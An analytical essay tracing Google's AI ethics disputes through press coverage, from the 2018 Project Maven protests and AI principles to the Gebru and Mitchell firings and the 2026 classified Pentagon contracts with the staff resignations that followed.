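In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, according to Gray (2018) in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. The New York Times reported on 4 April that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a protest letter. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, wrote that the alarm arose because software for interpreting video could also help the military aim drone strikes.

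CNET's *Project Maven*, a short item from May, relays Gizmodo's report that "around a dozen" employees were quitting. It repeats Google's earlier assurances that the work was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes" and used open-source object recognition software available to any Google Cloud customer. CNET said that it could not confirm the resignations, since the employees had spoken to Gizmodo anonymously, and that Google had not answered two requests for comment.

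That caveat was worth printing, because the number grew as other outlets repeated it. By 2 June, Fortune (2018) was reporting "at least a dozen", and five days later *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported "dozens". Gizmodo had talked to the people leaving, so about a dozen is the safer figure.

CNET quoted Google's assurances without examining them, and they are weaker than they sound. An officer can use software that picks out vehicles in drone footage to decide where to strike, even though the software is not itself a weapon, and Google would have no part in that decision. This is true whether or not the code is open source.

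On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Gizmodo also broke that news, as Fortune acknowledged. By then more than 4,000 employees had signed the letter. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the contract would end in late 2019, but Greene was in a better position to know.

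Google had not given up defence work. Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars. Even the exit from Maven became less clear in early 2019, when The Intercept (2019) obtained an email from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Walker repeated the promise not to renew the contract but appeared to hedge on whether Google would cut all ties with the project.

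### What the 2018 principles ruled out

Pichai published Google's AI principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. Google said it would not pursue AI projects "likely to cause overall harm". It ruled out weapons and other uses that "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violates international norms and technology that undermines human rights. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) also reported Pichai's statement that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The same day, Greene wrote *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) to reassure customers. She accepted that Google would now turn down certain government contracts, but said it was still doing everything it could within the guidelines to support the military.

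Peter Asaro, a media scholar at the New School in New York, had co-written a letter from academics opposing Google's military work. He called the weapons pledge "really strong" in Business Insider's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, but thought the surveillance clause left too much room for interpretation, asking "Who and what dictates the norm?" when standards differ so much around the world.

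The word "directly" in the clause on injury raises a similar problem. If software flags a truck in drone footage and a human analyst decides what to do, Google could argue that the software does not directly facilitate injury, while the employees who signed the letter would have said it does. So it is unclear whether the principles would have stopped Google from taking on Maven. The Associated Press reported that Google expected to talk to the Pentagon about how to finish the contract without violating the new rules, which suggests Google saw at least a possible conflict.

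CNET's article on the Duplex test came out less than three weeks later. As reproduced by Happy Ghana, the article calls the principles a "manifesto", explains that they followed an employee protest over Maven, and says that Google would not develop AI for weapons but would still pursue military contracts. This summary is accurate and more informative than a headline about weapons alone, but it omits surveillance, the exclusion closest to Maven's work on drone footage and the one Asaro trusted least.

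CNET mentioned the principles because Fox, the executive presenting Duplex, had referred to them when discussing questions about its release. "These are things we're figuring out as a tech community," Fox said. CNET did not report which principle he meant. Most of the exclusions are unrelated to a phone call to a restaurant, and the one about overall harm would cover it only if read very broadly.

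The disclosure script was far more useful to the people Duplex called than Google's principles were, because it was specific and anyone who answered a call could tell whether Google had followed it. Google wrote and interpreted the principles, and it also judged whether its contracts complied with them. Outsiders often could not read those contracts.

### The paper and the two departures

The next dispute began with a research paper on the risks of large language models, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell wrote with Emily Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, and others. In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of AI. Language models already mattered to Google's business because they help search engines and digital assistants interpret what people are asking for, as Fortune (2020) explained.

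After the researchers submitted the paper to a conference, Google told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google employees. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) traces the order to a last-minute video meeting in late November with an executive, Megan Kacholia. Gebru would not comply without further discussion. She wrote that if Google could not explain its reasons and answer her other concerns, she would resign after an appropriate amount of time. Google replied that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation with immediate effect and shut off her email.

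Gebru says Google fired her. Dean told staff that Google had accepted "her decision to resign". Dean's version requires a generous reading of Gebru's message, because she had set a condition and proposed to leave later, but Google ended her employment immediately.

An email also contributed to Gebru's departure. That same week she had written to an internal diversity group under the subject line "Silencing Marginalized Voices in Every Way Possible", and she said on Twitter that this email got her fired, according to NDTV. Dean also objected to the paper on academic grounds, saying it ignored recent research on reducing bias in language models. That may well have been a fair criticism, but researchers normally deal with missing references by adding them, so it does not explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn.

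Other outlets again broke the main stories. The newsletter Platformer obtained Dean's email to staff, and Axios obtained Pichai's 9 December memo to the whole company. Pichai apologised that the episode had "seeded doubts" and promised a review of how Google could have "led a more respectful process". CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* pointed out that he did not call Gebru's exit either a firing or a resignation.

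Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) described a backlash against the memo from people who doubted Google's commitment to academic freedom and diversity. Gebru, one of the few prominent Black women in the field, told VentureBeat that the memo was "dehumanizing" and played on the trope of the angry Black woman. MIT Technology Review (2020) then published an interview with her about her time at Google. The company declined to comment.

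On 18 February 2021 Google put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who would report to Dean. Fortune (2021) described the change as an attempt to stabilise the groups after months of chaos. Google's announcement mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell and did not address a call from members of the Ethical AI team to "rebuild trust", according to VentureBeat. Fortune (2021) reported that Mitchell announced on Twitter the next day that Google had fired her too. Google had put her under internal investigation a month earlier. It disputes that it removed the two women over their paper.

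Dean also apologised to staff that month, in an email about how Google reviewed "sensitive" research. He admitted it was not always clear what counted as sensitive, and promised a more unified process with guidance on who was accountable at each step. Bloomberg (2021) noted that he did not say whether the ethics team could critically examine technology used in Google's own products, the question the Gebru case had raised.

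### What Dean told CNET

At I/O in May 2021, Pichai presented LaMDA, a large language model for open-ended conversation, and described a future in which people would find information and organise their lives by talking to computers. He had told CNET much the same about the Assistant in 2016. The presentation did not mention the dispute over the ethics team. Google referred to the team only afterwards, when Dean spoke to CNET, according to The Verge's *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O*. The article credits the interview to CNET without naming the reporter.

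Dean conceded that the firings had been a real "reputational hit" and said Google had to "move past" them. "We are not shy of criticism of our own products," he told CNET, provided it came "with a lens towards facts and appropriate treatment of the broad set of work" Google was doing.

Dean went further here than in his February email by saying outright that researchers could criticise Google's products, but the condition he attached takes back some of that freedom. It closely resembles his December objection that the paper left out work on reducing bias, and Google would presumably still decide what counted as appropriate treatment. His concession about the damage to Google's reputation was also narrow, since in the remarks The Verge quotes he did not admit that the company had treated anyone badly or that the researchers were right.

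His critics were not persuaded. Gebru called the LaMDA presentation "ethics washing". Bender said that if Google was serious about the risks in the paper, it had "deliberately deprived themselves of highly relevant expertise" by firing two of its authors. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued that teams spend months preparing for I/O, so Google must already have planned to feature LaMDA when it fired Gebru. Her timeline is plausible, since the two events were less than six months apart, and it shows that Google had a commercial interest in the subject. It is much weaker evidence that Gebru lost her job because of that interest.

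### What the talk of trust left out

Asking about reputation is a sensible way to understand what Google did. When Google let the Maven contract expire, Asaro told the Associated Press that the decision was fundamental to its business, because Google needs people to trust it with their data. Reporting on staff dissent also explains why the 2018 principles existed. Employees were often the only people outside management who knew what was going on, so a reporter who ignored their complaints would have had little to use besides press releases.

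Coverage of the firings tended to overshadow what the paper said about the technology. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors published in March 2021, warned that language models produce abusive and racist text, reproduce racial and gender bias, and cannot reliably sort fact from fiction. It traced much of this to training on more web text than anyone could document properly. It also warned that people treat fluent language as a sign that somebody means it, even when a machine has only put together likely sequences of words.

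That last concern also applied to Duplex, but Duplex handled only a few narrow tasks. LaMDA was designed for open-ended conversation, so what it might say was not limited in the same way. The change from Duplex to LaMDA therefore made the paper's warnings more relevant to Google's products, which is hard to see in a story about whether a researcher quit or was fired.

In their post on LaMDA, the Google executives Zoubin Ghahramani and Eli Collins acknowledged that language models can internalise biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. The disagreement was about what Google was doing to address these risks. Bender noted that Google claimed to vet the language it used for training but gave no details, and told The Verge that she would very much like to know about "the vetting process (or lack thereof)". That would have been a good question for Dean, and he may have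 answered it in his interview with CNET. The Verge quoted only a few sentences of that interview, all about the firings and Google's attitude to criticism.

In early 2023, Google's new chatbot, Bard, made a mistake in a promotional video. Investors noticed, and the company's shares lost $100 billion of their value in a day. Tech Brew (2023) connected the reportedly rushed launch with the researchers' warnings two years earlier. One error in an advert is weak evidence of how often Bard was wrong, but it was the kind of failure the researchers had described.

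Google's promise to expand its ethics research is also hard to assess. In May 2021 Croak said the department would double to 200 people, with more funding, but gave no timeline or budget. A year later some former members told Tech Brew (2022) that they had seen little progress.

### What became of the weapons pledge

Google rewrote its AI principles on 4 February 2025 and dropped the commitments on weapons and surveillance that CNET had summarised in June 2018. Wired reported the change, and EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language had replaced the commitments.

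Google was negotiating with the Pentagon over classified work by the spring of 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported on 27 April that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". The number of signatures eventually rose from about 600 to about 1,000, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, still named Google on 1 May among eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

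*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) summarises in Chinese a BBC report that gives the fullest description of the terms. The contract lets the government use Google's models for any lawful purpose, but adds that they should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. In 2018 Google had ruled out AI for weapons regardless of human supervision. The new wording appears to permit even autonomous weapons with appropriate oversight, and does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

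Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that Google could not veto particular uses, had agreed to change its safety filters when the government asked, and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal, resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with its AI, and seemed to know little about how it was deployed. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts under its acceptable use policy and AI principles, and that staff can raise concerns safely. In 王's account of the reply, Google did not address the veto.

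In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Dean over lunch in the hope that he could stop the agreement. Turner also says that Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company then under pressure from the Pentagon, and reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 rewrite of those principles, unless Hassabis meant that they hadn't changed since then.

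Employees had less influence than in 2018. Nolan (2026) contrasts the two protests in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*; the first ended with Google giving up the contract. Competition from more willing companies probably explains part of the change, but it cannot explain all of it, since CNET's item on Maven had already mentioned that Amazon and Microsoft also provided services to the military. Before signing, Google had also removed its written pledge not to build AI for weapons, so the protesters could no longer hold it to that promise.

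Some of them left instead. A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, followed in October. She objected to Google's existing military contracts rather than to a speculative AI apocalypse (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She spoke under her own name anyway and said colleagues kept quiet because they feared for their careers.
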